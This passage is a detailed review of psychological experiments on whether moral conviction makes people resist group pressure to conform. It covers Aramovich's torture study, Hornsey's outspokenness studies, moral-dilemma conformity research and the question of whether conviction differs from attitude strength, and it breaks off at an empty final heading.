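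The missing comparison matters more for the effect of conviction, because that effect is much smaller. People with strong convictions may simply give more consistent answers from one day to the next. If so, they would have changed their answers less than others even without pressure from a group, and some of the 0.32 would reflect this consistency rather than resistance to pressure. The researchers could have measured and subtracted this difference by having some students answer twice without seeing anyone else's opinion, much as researchers who test language models subtract the rate at which answers change when nobody objects.

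#### One side of one issue

The moral-mandate account also predicts that conviction protects people from group pressure whichever side they are on, so someone who believes that torturing a terrorist is a moral duty should resist a group of opponents just as well. The experiment could not test this because its sample included no such people. Nearly every society condemns torture in principle, so participants who held out against the group could draw on support from outside the room. A student defending a less widely shared opinion might have found it harder.

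#### Private answers moments later

Students gave nearly the same answers after they disconnected from the group as before. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.91, and conviction did not predict any further change between them. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) lists the experiment as showing more conformity in public than in private, but the averages differ by only 0.03 points, which was not significant.

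Aramovich and colleagues reason that if students had only been avoiding an argument, they would have gone back toward −2.28 when they answered in private. They didn't, which is some evidence that the group changed their minds, but they gave their private answers almost immediately and still expected to meet the group. Asking them again a week later, after they had learned that the discussion would never happen, would have been a better test of whether they accepted the group's view.

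The researchers say that others should repeat the experiment without computers. In one study that Capuano and Chekroun review, people conformed less online than face to face. Pressure may therefore be stronger in person, and nobody has tested whether conviction would still make the same difference there.

### Students who learned that they were outnumbered

Before the torture experiment, Hornsey, Majkut and colleagues (2003) asked in *On being loud and proud* whether opposition might make people with moral convictions more outspoken. The spiral of silence, a well-known theory in communication research, predicts that people keep quiet when they think they are in a minority, which makes their opinion seem even rarer and silences more of them. But a meta-analysis of 17 studies had found only a tiny correlation (r = 0.054) between how much support people thought their views had and how willing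 they were to express them. In a study of Israeli opinion about the future of the Palestinian territories, both hawks and doves were at least as willing to speak out when the government opposed them as when it agreed with them.

Hornsey and colleagues ran their first experiment with students at the University of Queensland. They kept the 205 who supported legal recognition of gay couples and measured their "moral basis" using the three questions about moral correctness, personal principles and moral stance. Each student then saw three graphs that supposedly summarised surveys of the university's students over three years. In one version, an average of 85% of students agreed with the participant about gay couples and 8% disagreed; the other version reversed the figures.

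The students next rated how willing they would be to do six things for the cause if they had the time and opportunity. The researchers classed three as private (signing a petition, voting in a referendum and voting for a party that favoured reform) and three as public (signing a letter to a newspaper, handing out leaflets and attending a rally). Classing a petition as private is debatable, because other people can often read the names on it.

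This experiment defined conformity differently from the torture experiment. Students counted as conforming if they became less willing to act on their opinion after learning that the university disagreed, and as counter-conforming if they became more willing. Nobody asked them again whether they supported legal recognition.

On private actions, students with a weak moral basis conformed, being more willing to act when the university agreed with them than when it did not (a standardised difference of 0.20). Students with a strong moral basis were about equally willing either way. On public actions, the university's view had no clear effect on students with a weak moral basis, while those with a strong one were slightly more willing to act when the university disagreed with them (0.16). This evidence of counter-conformity was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085).

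The second experiment involved 110 students who supported a government apology to Aboriginal Australians. Leaflets and rallies are aimed at the general public, so the researchers replaced them with two situations involving other members of the university. Students rated how willing they would be to express their true opinion if the issue came up with another student on a bus, or in a tutorial, and the other person took the opposite view.

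The pattern was almost the same. Only students with a weak moral basis for their views conformed in their private intentions. Opposition again made students with a strong moral basis somewhat more willing to speak in public, but the effect again narrowly missed significance (p = 0.082). Two results in the same direction are better evidence than either one alone, but Hornsey and colleagues call the evidence for counter-conformity from their first experiment relatively weak, and consider the effect subtle even after the second.

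When the analysis also adjusted for how strongly the students supported each cause, the link between moral basis and resistance to the group in private intentions remained significant in the first experiment but not in the second (p = 0.079). This adjustment was crude because all the students were supporters and their answers could take only three values.

These experiments have an advantage over the torture experiment because the researchers controlled whether each student saw support or opposition. They could compare the two directly, and ordinary fluctuation in people's answers could not produce the difference. But they had no neutral version without information about the university, so apparent counter-conformity could mean either that students with a strong moral basis became more determined when they were outnumbered, or that they relaxed when they learned that 85% of their peers already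 agreed with them.

#### Why opposition might make people more outspoken

In their second experiment, Hornsey and colleagues measured how much outnumbered students wanted to convert the others. This wish did not explain the result, though the researchers had first suspected that it did.

How strongly students identified with the university mattered more. Among those who identified with it weakly and had a strong moral basis, opposition considerably increased public intentions (standardised difference 0.53, p < 0.01). Students who identified strongly with it showed no counter-conformity. This fits the suspicion that conviction protects people less against pressure from friends than from strangers. People have less to lose by defying a group they care little about, because they don't have to balance their principles against loyalty to it.

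The researchers suggest that speaking out in public also reminds people of what they stand for. A student who argues for an apology in a tutorial shows herself and the others that she is someone who holds that view. Backing down in front of them could damage this self-image more than keeping quiet at home would. This explanation resembles Skitka's account of moral mandates as a way of affirming one's values, but the experiments did not test it.

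### From intentions to behaviour

Hornsey and colleagues acknowledged that people might have reported how they would like to behave. In 2007, Hornsey, Smith and Begg compared intentions with behaviour and found counter-conformity only in the intentions. Aramovich and colleagues point out that this result justified the concern.

In the first of two experiments, the researchers again told 100 students who supported an apology to Aboriginal Australians that most of the university either agreed or disagreed with them. The students then rated how comfortable, relaxed and safe they would feel giving their true opinion on the bus or in the tutorial. As in 2003, those with a strong moral basis gave higher ratings when told they were in the minority than when told they were in the majority.

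The students also wrote their opinion in their own words. They then learned that a student newspaper distributed throughout Queensland wanted to print some of these pieces with the writer's full name and degree, and they rated how much they wanted theirs to appear. Agreeing required no further effort because they had already written the piece, so a refusal would more likely reflect reluctance to be identified.

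Students' willingness to publish their opinion now did not depend on whether the university agreed with them, whether their moral basis was strong or weak. It was also only weakly related to their ratings of how they would feel speaking out (r = 0.16, not significant). About 65% of all the students showed little desire to see their opinion in print.

But the students with a strong moral basis were still more willing to publish than the others, whether in the majority or the minority. Conviction made people more outspoken, but opposition did not add to the effect. Because even the students with a weak moral basis did not conform on this measure, the experiment is less informative about whether conviction protects people from conformity.

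The second experiment involved 169 students who supported voluntary euthanasia. This time the majority consisted of people in Queensland, and the researchers also asked how likely the law was to change in the direction the students wanted. Among students who expected little change, those with a strong moral basis for their view again said they would be more at ease speaking out if they were in the minority, but being in the minority had no effect on their willingness to publish.

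Among students who expected the law to change, the results for publishing were reversed. Those with a strong moral basis conformed. They were less willing to put their names to their opinion when they were in the minority, while those with a weak moral basis were more willing. The researchers had not predicted this. They guessed that students who cared less about the moral side may have seen no need to speak when their cause was already winning. The finding depends on an interaction among three variables in a fairly small sample, so it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. But it counts against the idea that moral conviction always makes people resist the majority.

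Asking to appear in a newspaper only partly tests behaviour, because students answered by choosing a number and did not have to face anyone. Pressure would probably be greater in person, so the experiment may have overestimated how many people would speak out.

The torture experiment measured what people told a group, which is better evidence of resistance than what people say they would do, but participants only had to choose an answer on a screen. Together, the experiments suggest that conviction helps some people keep their opinion when their peers disagree. They give little support to the stronger claim that disagreement makes these people bolder.

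### People's predictions about their own resistance

The difference between intended and actual resistance extends beyond Hornsey's students. Ohio State University's *Why resisting social pressure is harder than you think* (2025) reports that most people think they would be more likely than the average person to resist an illegal or immoral command. In the underlying study, *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication* (2025), Mazzocco and Reitler asked 414 adults to read a vivid first-person account of Milgram's experiment and predict what they and an average person would do.

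The participants expected much less obedience than Milgram had found, and they expected themselves to disobey more than the average person. Half of them had first learned that 65% of Milgram's participants obeyed to the end, but this made no significant difference to their predictions for themselves. They apparently accepted, or at least did not dispute, that most people had obeyed, but they did not conclude that they probably would have too.

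Milgram had already found such optimism about other people. According to *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, people who read his plan expected only a few participants to press the last switch, which supposedly delivered 450 volts. They thought about how cruel someone would have to be to do it and gave too little weight to the person's situation.

Mazzocco and Reitler did not put their own participants under pressure, so they could compare the predictions only with what other people had done in the 1960s. Other researchers have compared predictions with behavior in the same situation. During a supposed study of sensory deprivation, an experimenter made an unethical request of 149 people. Of these, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported the experimenter to a higher authority. When the researchers described the situation to another 138 people,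 only 4% thought they would obey. Among the 149, those who obeyed did not differ significantly in personality or background from those who resisted.

Both studies concern orders from an authority rather than disagreement with peers. Neither measured moral conviction, so they can't show that people with strong convictions overestimate themselves more than others do. But they make it risky to treat statements such as "I would speak up" as evidence of what someone will do, and most of the evidence for counter-conformity consists of such statements.

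People may overestimate their resistance to pressure partly because they see their moral views as their own and not their group's. In three studies with 320, 364 and 300 participants, Novak and Skitka asked people how far their attitudes expressed their personal identity and how far they expressed their group memberships. The studies covered six issues and included a sample from India. Personal identity predicted moral conviction in all three, and social identity did not add to the prediction. Someone who sees an opinion as a matter of individual conscience may find it hard to imagine giving it up because four strangers disagree. The strangers can still influence them, and the same person may keep quiet for reasons unrelated to what they believe. In *How do you know someone's vegan?* (Bolderdijk and Cornelissen, 2022), many vegetarians and vegans declined to sign a petition for vegan food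 after seeing the majority refuse.

### The lack of replications

No direct replication of the torture experiment appears to exist. Capuano and Chekroun searched psychology databases for conformity research published from 2004 to 2022 and selected 41 experimental articles. Only the one reporting the torture experiment tests moral conviction. Their list is incomplete because it omits the 2007 experiments by Hornsey's team. But Novak and Skitka, writing in 2025, also mention no replication, and still cite the same three papers, from 2003, 2007 and 2012, as evidence that conviction protects people against pressure to conform.

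Hornsey's team repeated its own result for intentions, using different issues and similar methods. But the evidence that conviction reduces conformity inside an apparently live group comes from one sample of 163 students, with p = 0.03. If the true effect is as large as Aramovich and colleagues found, a repeat with the same number of people would have only a little more than an even chance of detecting it. Researchers would need nearly 300 participants for an 80% chance, and more if the original experiment overestimated the effect, as small studies with barely significant results often do. They would also need additional participants who answer twice without seeing a group, to tell resistance from ordinary consistency.

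## Moral questions on which people do conform

People can answer a moral question without having a moral conviction about it. For example, a psychologist might ask whether it is right to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. The question is about killing, but most people have never needed an opinion on the case, have nothing at stake, and may answer within seconds. Similarly, someone who reads about a stranger's quarrel over a wedding invitation can call the bride selfish without feeling that this judgment reflects their core sense of right and wrong. Opposition to torture is often different, because many people held that view before any researcher asked about it.

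Psychologists have repeatedly put people under group pressure as they judged trolley cases and quarrels between strangers, and many people go along with the group. These researchers did not ask participants how much moral conviction they felt, so the results are better evidence about conformity on moral topics than about the effect of conviction.

### Sacrificing one person to save others

*Morality and Conformity* (Kundu and Cummins, 2013) applied Asch's method to moral decisions. Participants judged moral dilemmas either alone or with a group of actors who also gave answers. According to *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024), participants' judgments moved toward the actors' both for acts that people normally permit and for acts they normally condemn.

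*Conformorality* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012) compared violations of moral norms, social norms and decency. People conformed least on moral norms but still did so, especially when the group's social presence was strong. When participants only read the others' answers on a screen and typed their own, the conformity effect disappeared. The students in the torture experiment also saw answers only on a screen, yet they moved about two points, so physical presence can't be essential.

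In trolley dilemmas, deontological judgments, which follow a principle such as never killing an innocent person, conflict with consequentialist judgments, which follow from an outcome such as saving the most lives. In two studies reported in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) gave some participants made-up figures for how earlier participants had answered each dilemma, and gave others none. People conformed strongly to majorities that refused to sacrifice one person, but very little to majorities that accepted the sacrifice.

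This asymmetry could reflect conviction. Someone who refuses on principle to kill resembles a person with a moral mandate, while someone who decides by counting lives may feel less bound by their answer. Bostyn and Roets instead attribute the asymmetry to concern for reputation. People worry about having a friend or ally who would sacrifice others for the greater good, so they are reluctant to appear consequentialist themselves, even when most others have given consequentialist answers.

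Their design can't separate these explanations, because they recorded judgments only after participants had seen the figures. Hennig and Rebholz (2022), in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, therefore used the same ten dilemmas but also asked some participants for an initial judgment. They reported the results in *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research*, the abstract of a conference talk that they later withdrew. They found the original asymmetry among the 242 people who answered only once, but both kinds of majority influenced the final judgments of the 483 who answered before and after seeing the figures. The asymmetry may therefore depend on the procedure, though a withdrawn talk is weak evidence.

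A similar asymmetry appears with a single adviser. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave people advice on nine sacrificial dilemmas, along with some explanation. Deontological advice increased deontological choices, but utilitarian advice had little effect, whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

#### Video meetings with four actors

Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2024), in *Online Moral Conformity*, moved Asch's method to Zoom. They recruited 120 Polish adults and excluded psychology students. Half the participants answered twelve dilemmas alone with the experimenter. The other half answered after four actors posing as participants. On eight of the dilemmas, all four actors gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research. On the other four dilemmas, which were fillers, the actors mostly disagreed with one another to reduce suspicion.

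On all eight dilemmas, the answers of people in a group were closer to the actors' than the answers of people alone. The difference was statistically significant on four. The clearest comparison comes from the four dilemmas in which the participant imagines doing the harm personally:

| Act | Actors' answer | Accepted it alone | Accepted it in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting a dying crewman to save a submarine's air | No | 68% | 57% |
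| Breaking the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bomb | No | 78% | 62% |
| Sending a daughter into child pornography to feed the family | Yes | 0% | 17% |
| Killing a healthy man for his organs to save five patients | Yes | 0% | 15% |

The results were significant in every case except the submarine one. Pressure to accept harm worked about as well as pressure to refuse it, unlike in Bostyn and Roets's work with written figures. In the fourth significant case, a clinic director could end a poisoned woman's dialysis, killing her, to spare two other patients from possible nausea. Only 5% of participants accepted this when alone, compared with 23% in the group. The published analysis classes the actors' "yes" as pressure toward the consequentialist answer, but the act is wrong by consequentialist reasoning too, so some of those participants were agreeing to something with almost no argument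 in its favor.

In *Online Moral Conformity Revisited*, Fedorov and Steshova (2025) repeated the experiment in Russia with deliberate changes. Their 104 participants, aged 18 to 28, judged 15 situations, including trolley cases, dilemmas the researchers call factual, and scenarios by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Participants conformed under both consequentialist and deontological pressure, and conformity did not differ significantly between the trolley and factual dilemmas. This is good evidence that the basic effect is not limited to one country or one set of stories.

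#### Who conforms

An average effect could mean that most people yield a little or that a few yield a lot. In *Moral Conformity and Individual Traits*, Fedorov (2025) compared each of 252 people's answers with and without pressure. Marked conformity in at least one direction appeared in 34% of them, and the participants fell into four groups that responded to pressure differently. Consequentialist and deontological pressure were again equally effective.

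Fedorov also measured the Big Five personality traits, the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, ethical dispositions, and the wish to look good to others. None was related to conformity, and men and women did not differ. Fedorov suggests that the mechanism is therefore universal, but this leaves the other 66% unexplained. Moral conviction is not a personality trait, so it remains a possible explanation.

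### Good people and bad people

Bocian and colleagues asked 103 Polish students to judge people instead of acts. The students received 20 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a woman spanking her child with a spatula for poor grades, or someone getting a job because her father knows the boss. They decided at home whether each person was "mainly good" or "mainly bad". About two weeks later they judged the same people aloud, after three actors who always gave the opposite of the student's earlier answer. The students switched their answers 43% of the time.

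In a second study, 138 British students did the same in virtual reality, facing three computer-generated figures. Students who believed that people controlled the figures switched 30% of the time, compared with 26% for those who believed that an AI controlled them, a difference that was not significant. Bocian and colleagues think the students were treating the others' answers as information, which is plausible because people have little reason to seek an AI's approval and because the descriptions were hard to judge. The researchers had picked behaviour that earlier raters placed near the middle of a five-point scale of wrongness.

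The study had no control group, so some students might have switched anyway. The researchers reply that moral judgments made about a week apart correlate at 0.6 to 0.7, but judgments with those correlations are not very stable. If opinion is evenly split and two yes-or-no answers correlate at *r*, the share of people who change their answer is (1 − *r*)/2, or 15 to 20% here. That would account for well under half of the switching in front of real people, but more than half of it in virtual reality. The published significance tests don't show how many students would have switched anyway, because they compare switches from good to bad with switches from bad to good. In the case of a cheerleader who booed her own team, 56 of 103 students switched, but the test gave p = 0.89 because about equal numbers switched in each direction.

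Students conformed less when someone had caused harm (32%) than when someone had been unfair, disloyal, disrespectful of authority or impure (46 to 52%). Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told people how common various behaviours were and found that they changed their views more about fairness and convention than about harm. Kimbrough and Thrasher (2025), in *Rethinking the moral–conventional divide*, likewise conclude that harm constrains moral judgments but that those judgments still shift with perceived social approval.

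The students were about as firm about breaches of ordinary manners, such as talking loudly on the phone in a cinema (36%), as they were about harm, so their resistance to pressure on harm may not come from moral conviction. Bocian and colleagues suggest that the breaches of manners were less ambiguous, and the same may be true of the harms. The greater resistance on questions of harm also shrank in virtual reality, where it was significant only in comparison with disrespect for authority.

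### Quarrels posted on Reddit

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that used no actors or arguments. The researchers took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In one, the poster had not told their partner that they were a millionaire. The researchers collected 54,827 verdicts that Reddit users had given on these posts and used a language model to classify how certain each commenter sounded.

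They then recruited 2,159 adults online and registered the study's plan in advance. Each participant read two dilemmas, decided whether the poster was at fault, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw what share of Reddit users agreed and disagreed with them. Another saw how many people on each side were certain, without learning which side was larger. A third saw both, and a control group sorted each dilemma by topic. Everyone then gave their verdict and confidence rating again.

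Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident in it, and as strengthened if the person kept the verdict and became more confident.

| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened, where confidence could still rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How divided others were | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
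| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Learning only how divided other people were therefore tripled the rate of weakening. This evidence is unusually clean because the experiment had a control group, which the torture experiment lacked. The effect is still modest. Even in the condition where weakening was most common, about 84% of judgments did not weaken, and the 15.9% that did include cases where people lost some confidence but kept their verdict.

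The display had the most effect on people in the minority. Among participants who saw only the division of opinion, 27.3% of minority judgments weakened, compared with 7.9% of majority judgments. However, participants were in the minority because they gave an unusual verdict, not because they were randomly assigned to it. Some may have misread the story or answered carelessly, which would make them more willing to reconsider.

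#### Confidence and allies

People who began more confident were less likely to weaken. The odds of weakening were 46% lower at the highest confidence rating ("certain") than at the lowest ("uncertain"), after adjusting for what participants saw and for several personal characteristics. The published coefficients imply that, in the condition that showed only the division of opinion, this difference in confidence offset about 14 percentage points of extra disagreement. A certain person who learned that 64% of others disagreed was about as likely to weaken as an uncertain person who learned that 50% did.

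The scale may understate the effect of confidence, because participants at the bottom of it could weaken their verdict only by reversing it. But participants were also easily confident about these quarrels. In more than half of all cases, they gave the top confidence rating to their first judgment of a stranger they had just read about. People can be this certain without any moral conviction.

Confidence has a similar role in live discussion. *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* (2024) describes two studies, with 3,288 and 582 participants, in which people judged controversial acts and then discussed them in groups of three. The groups that agreed often contained people who held extreme views with low confidence, along with a highly confident moderate, who had the most influence on the group's judgment.

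Other people's certainty also mattered in Chen's experiment. When participants saw only how certain each side was, their judgments weakened 18.5% of the time if their own side was less certain and 5.3% of the time otherwise. When they also saw each side's size, their judgments still weakened less when the people who agreed with them were more certain, but their opponents' certainty had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that confident allies may help a minority hold out, which would fit the torture experiment, where one mild ally made a large difference.

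The direct evidence on minorities supports that suggestion only weakly. Among outnumbered participants who saw both displays, 18.1% of judgments weakened when their allies were at least as certain as the majority, and 20.3% when their allies were less certain, which was not a significant difference. Confident allies made a clear difference only to people already in the majority (4.0% against 11.7%). If confident allies do keep judgments from weakening, they do so for mistaken judgments as well as sound ones.

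Judgments about grave harms weakened roughly as often as those about etiquette, although the researchers had few dilemmas of each kind to compare. This is further reason not to infer conviction from the seriousness of a subject.

### Do these results refute the protective effect of conviction?

Bocian and colleagues conclude that moral convictions are open to group influence, even though theorists have described them as inflexible. On this view, people overrate their moral independence, and conviction does little or nothing to protect them from group pressure. But the researchers chose descriptions that people found ambivalent, and never asked the students whether their verdicts were convictions. Chen and colleagues are more cautious, and warn readers not to treat their confidence ratings as measures of conviction. They also left out dilemmas on distressing topics such as death, race and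 sex, on which convictions are probably more common.

An average rate of conformity can't refute a claim about differences between people. Suppose that 40% of people with weak convictions yield to a group and 20% of those with strong convictions do. If three quarters of the participants have weak convictions, 35% will yield overall. The total would be the same if everyone had a 35% chance of yielding, regardless of conviction. Researchers who did not measure conviction can't tell these two situations apart.

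Most of this work is best read as showing what happens when conviction is weak or unknown. Paruzel-Czachura and her co-authors suggest that their participants may have had only weak preferences and taken the group's agreement as a guide, and they ask whether people would have conformed less on abortion.

Weak preference is a poor explanation for two of their results, though, because people are unlikely to regard sending a child into pornography or killing a healthy man for his organs as matters of taste. With about 60 people in each condition, nobody who answered alone accepted either act, but nine or ten accepted each one after four strangers had. The researchers did not ask again in private, so those who conformed may have disagreed with what they said aloud, or been playing along with a far-fetched puzzle.

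In *When Group Influence Is More or Less Likely*, Cornwell, Jago and Higgins (2019) tested conformity on moral norms that nearly everyone accepts. Participants often matched a group that gave the wrong answer, more so on the more ambiguous issues. This study did follow up in private, and participants generally still agreed with the group. Results like these are evidence against the idea that people are immune to pressure on questions they consider clearly moral, though people with strong convictions may still yield less than people who hold the same opinion without them.

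If defenders of the modest claim explain every case of conformity by saying that the person can't have had a real conviction, no result could ever count against the claim. They have to measure conviction before the group speaks and accept the result, even if people with strong convictions conform.

### An experiment that could decide

Chen's design already has most of the necessary parts, including a control group and a large sample. The main addition would be to ask participants the standard questions about core moral beliefs and about right and wrong for each issue, along with questions about certainty and importance. Asking about morality may make people see an issue in moral terms, so the researchers should ask at an earlier session, or vary whether they ask at all.

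They could then estimate how far each person moves toward the opposing view:

movement = b₀ + b₁G + b₂M + b₃C + b₄(G × M) + b₅(G × C)

G is 1 if the participant learns that most others disagree and 0 if they learn nothing about others, M is moral conviction, and C is certainty. The coefficient b₂ measures any tendency of people with strong convictions to give steadier answers when no one disagrees with them, and b₄ measures the protective effect of conviction. A clearly negative b₄ means that conviction reduces the group's influence beyond any effect of certainty, while a value close to zero in a large study would count strongly against the claim. A full analysis would treat importance and starting position in the same way.

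Each participant should judge several issues, some of which they see as moral and some of which they don't. Researchers could then compare how much each person conforms on the two kinds of issue, so that they don't mistake general stubbornness for moral conviction. The sample should include enough people with strong convictions about the issues, and trolley cases and Reddit quarrels may not evoke them. To avoid the limits of the torture experiment, researchers should also recruit people on both sides of each issue and ask for their answers in private some weeks later.

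The researchers who ran the Zoom study plan further work, and their project summary, published by Poland's National Science Centre (NCN), opens with abortion, the death penalty and immigration. These issues are more promising than trolley problems for studying moral conviction, but the researchers would still have to ask each participant about it.

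## Whether moral conviction differs from a strong attitude

Measuring moral conviction alongside certainty and importance is useful only if conviction is a different property from the other two. The title of a 2005 paper by Skitka, Bauman and Sargis asks whether it is "another contributor to attitude strength or something more". Later research suggests that conviction predicts some outcomes that certainty and importance do not. Psychologists still disagree about whether this makes it distinct from attitude strength or one more kind of attitude strength. There is also evidence that conviction makes an attitude more resistant to practical arguments but not to moral ones.

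### Certainty, importance, extremity and religious conviction

In the torture experiment, Aramovich and colleagues measured four properties of the students' attitudes besides moral conviction. None of the four is necessary or sufficient for high moral conviction.

| Property | Measure in the torture experiment | High without moral conviction | Low despite moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | How sure people are that theirs is "the right way to think and feel" about the issue (1 to 5) | A cook is sure that sugar ruins a tomato sauce | A nurse sees force-feeding a hunger striker as a grave moral question and can't settle it |
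| Importance | How much the attitude matters to them personally (1 to 5) | A farmer defends a subsidy only because his income depends on it | A man thinks whaling is wrong but rarely gives it a thought |
| Extremity | Distance from the midpoint of a scale from −3 to +3 | A commuter detests a new station's architecture | A visitor weighs the suffering of zoo animals against the survival of their species and ends up slightly opposed to zoos |
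| Religious conviction | How far the attitude relates to their religious beliefs (1 to 5) | A believer fasts because the faith requires it and sees nothing wrong in others eating | An atheist opposes torture |

A man may be certain that he should never eat insects, rate the idea at −3 and care a great deal about avoiding it. This is a strong preference if he doesn't mind his neighbour eating crickets, but a moral conviction if he thinks the neighbour is doing wrong because crickets can suffer, even if his ratings for certainty, extremity and importance are the same in both cases.

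The wording of the certainty question makes it harder to separate moral conviction from a strong attitude, because "the right way to think and feel" could mean the correct way or the morally right way. Someone who gives a high rating for moral reasons is partly reporting moral conviction, so researchers who adjust for that rating may remove some of the conviction they want to study.

### Evidence that conviction is a separate property

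In *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others*, Bauman and Helzer (2023) describe a laboratory study from the 2005 paper. At the beginning of the semester, students had reported their attitudes to abortion in class and completed several measures of attitude strength. In the laboratory, each expected to meet another student and learned that this student was strongly pro-choice. In the meeting room, a bag and jacket lay on one chair and the spare chairs were stacked on the far side. The experimenter pretended not to know where the other student had gone, told the participant to fetch a chair and sit down, and went out to look. When he came back, he measured the distance between the two chairs.

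Stronger moral convictions predicted sitting further from the absent student's chair among pro-life students and closer to it among pro-choice students. A stronger attitude of any kind might have the same effect, but the result remained after the researchers adjusted for attitude strength, which supports the view that moral conviction is distinct. Another team later found similar effects with a supposedly pro-life student and with other issues.

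The 2005 paper also included surveys on issues such as capital punishment and nuclear power. People with stronger moral convictions felt less comfortable dealing with those who disagreed, whether as close friends and romantic partners or as shopkeepers and doctors. This held after adjusting for how extreme the attitude was, how important it was and how central it was to the person. The surveys measured how people felt about associating with those who disagreed, so the results support one premise of the argument for resistance but don't show that anyone resists.

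#### Stability over time

In *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, Luttrell and Togans (2020) asked people about the same attitudes twice. Their five studies covered 19 topics, and 1,395 people completed both surveys. They estimated a slope for how closely people's second answers followed their first. A slope of 1 means someone who began one point more favourable than average was still one point more favourable later, and a slope of 0 means the first answer did not help predict the second. In the table, "weaker" and "stronger" mean one standard deviation below and above average moral conviction.

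| Topics | Planned gap | People | Slope, weaker conviction | Slope, stronger conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 2 months | 454 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Barack Obama, football, fast food, coffee, Muslims | 3 weeks | 148 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gambling, organic food, immigration reform, gun control, police officers | 2 days | 136 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Genetically modified food, recycling, vegetarianism, Donald Trump, Walmart | 2 weeks | 85 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
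| Affirmative action, marijuana legalisation, same-sex marriage | 1 month | 572 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Attitudes with a stronger moral basis were more stable in every study. The difference remained significant in four of them after the researchers adjusted for certainty, ambivalence and the other measures of attitude strength in each study. In the study of alcohol, it was no longer significant (p = 0.09). Certainty also predicted greater stability in four of the studies, but importance did not. In two studies, people's attitudes were less stable when they rated the topic as more important, with the other measures held constant. Moral conviction therefore seems to be distinct from importance.

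The effect of conviction was small and varied by topic, but two further analyses make it more convincing. People who moralised many topics were not reliably more stable in general (p = 0.31), so the effect does not seem to arise because stubborn people moralise more. The effect was also no stronger for topics that people on average saw as more moral. It depended on how each person saw the particular topic, as the definition of moral conviction implies.

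These results also help estimate how much of the apparent resistance in the torture experiment may have been ordinary consistency. Across all five studies, the slope was 0.85 for stronger convictions and 0.73 for weaker ones. For a student who began two points from the average opinion, that difference amounts to about a quarter of a point (0.12 × 2). In the torture experiment, the same difference in conviction corresponded to about two thirds of a point. If opinions about torture follow the same pattern as those in the five studies, consistency could explain part of the protective effect but probably not most of it.

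### Evidence that conviction is a form of strength

The main objection to treating moral conviction as separate is that it overlaps with other properties of an attitude. In the torture experiment, it correlated at 0.47 with certainty, 0.53 with importance, 0.42 with religious conviction and 0.29 with extremity. The published correlations imply that these four properties together accounted for about 44% of the variation in students' moral conviction scores.

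That overlap does not decide the matter, because certainty and importance correlated with each other at 0.48 and psychologists still treat them as two properties. But it makes the results depend heavily on how well researchers measured the others. Aramovich and colleagues used one question each for certainty, importance and religious conviction. Answers to a single question contain a good deal of noise, since people misread it, hesitate between two numbers or would choose differently the next day. Noise makes a correlation look smaller than it is:

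true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. The two conviction questions correlated at 0.75, which gives their average a reliability of about 0.86. If the importance question had a reliability of 0.70, a plausible guess, its true correlation with conviction would be 0.53 / √(0.86 × 0.70), or about 0.68. Conviction and importance would then share 47% of their variation, compared with 28% based on the raw correlation of 0.53. Adjusting for the noisy importance answers would therefore remove only part of the effect of importance, and the rest could look like an effect of conviction.

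Aramovich and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated their analyses with only one of the two conviction questions and got equivalent results, so conviction did not outperform the controls merely because they had measured it better. However, this check does not remove the noise from the controls.

In this experiment, the choice of controls seems to matter more than measurement error. The estimated effect of moral conviction does not shrink after correcting all the single-question measures for an assumed reliability of 0.70, but it does shrink if religious conviction is left out. The published correlations imply that the effect would then have been about −0.18 instead of −0.32, and no longer statistically significant. Moral and religious conviction overlapped but had opposite relationships with conformity, so adjusting for one made the other look stronger. The researchers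 had a good reason to include religious conviction, because many people regard the two as inseparable. The result can be read as evidence that moral conviction protects people against conformity once its religious component is set aside, or as a sign that the best evidence for resistance depends on one choice of control variable. The second reading is another reason to repeat the experiment.

#### A source of strength or one of its forms

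Even perfect measurement would not settle whether moral conviction is distinct from attitude strength. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) review a long dispute over whether the features of a strong attitude reflect one underlying dimension or several. Researchers often approach such questions with factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of a shared underlying property. According to Luttrell and Togans, the measures of attitude strength do not consistently form one group, and each has its own effects.

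If attitude strength is a set of separate properties, moral conviction can be one of them and still be distinct from certainty and importance. Luttrell and Togans include it among the properties that predict a strong attitude. Skitka and colleagues treat it as different in kind, and object when researchers use importance as a substitute for it. The disagreement is partly about what to call "strength" and partly about cause and effect. Seeing an issue in moral terms might make people more certain and more involved, which would make conviction a source of strength. Conviction might also be one more sign that an attitude is already strong.

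There is some evidence for the second possibility. In *Identifying the antecedents of moral conviction*, White studied 460 people and found that those with more intense attitudes on more personally relevant issues had stronger moral convictions. If people come to care about an issue before they describe it as a matter of right and wrong, the strength of their earlier attitude could explain both the moral description and the later resistance to conformity. Surveys and regression can't easily show which came first, so researchers have tried to change conviction directly.

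### Changing only the moral label

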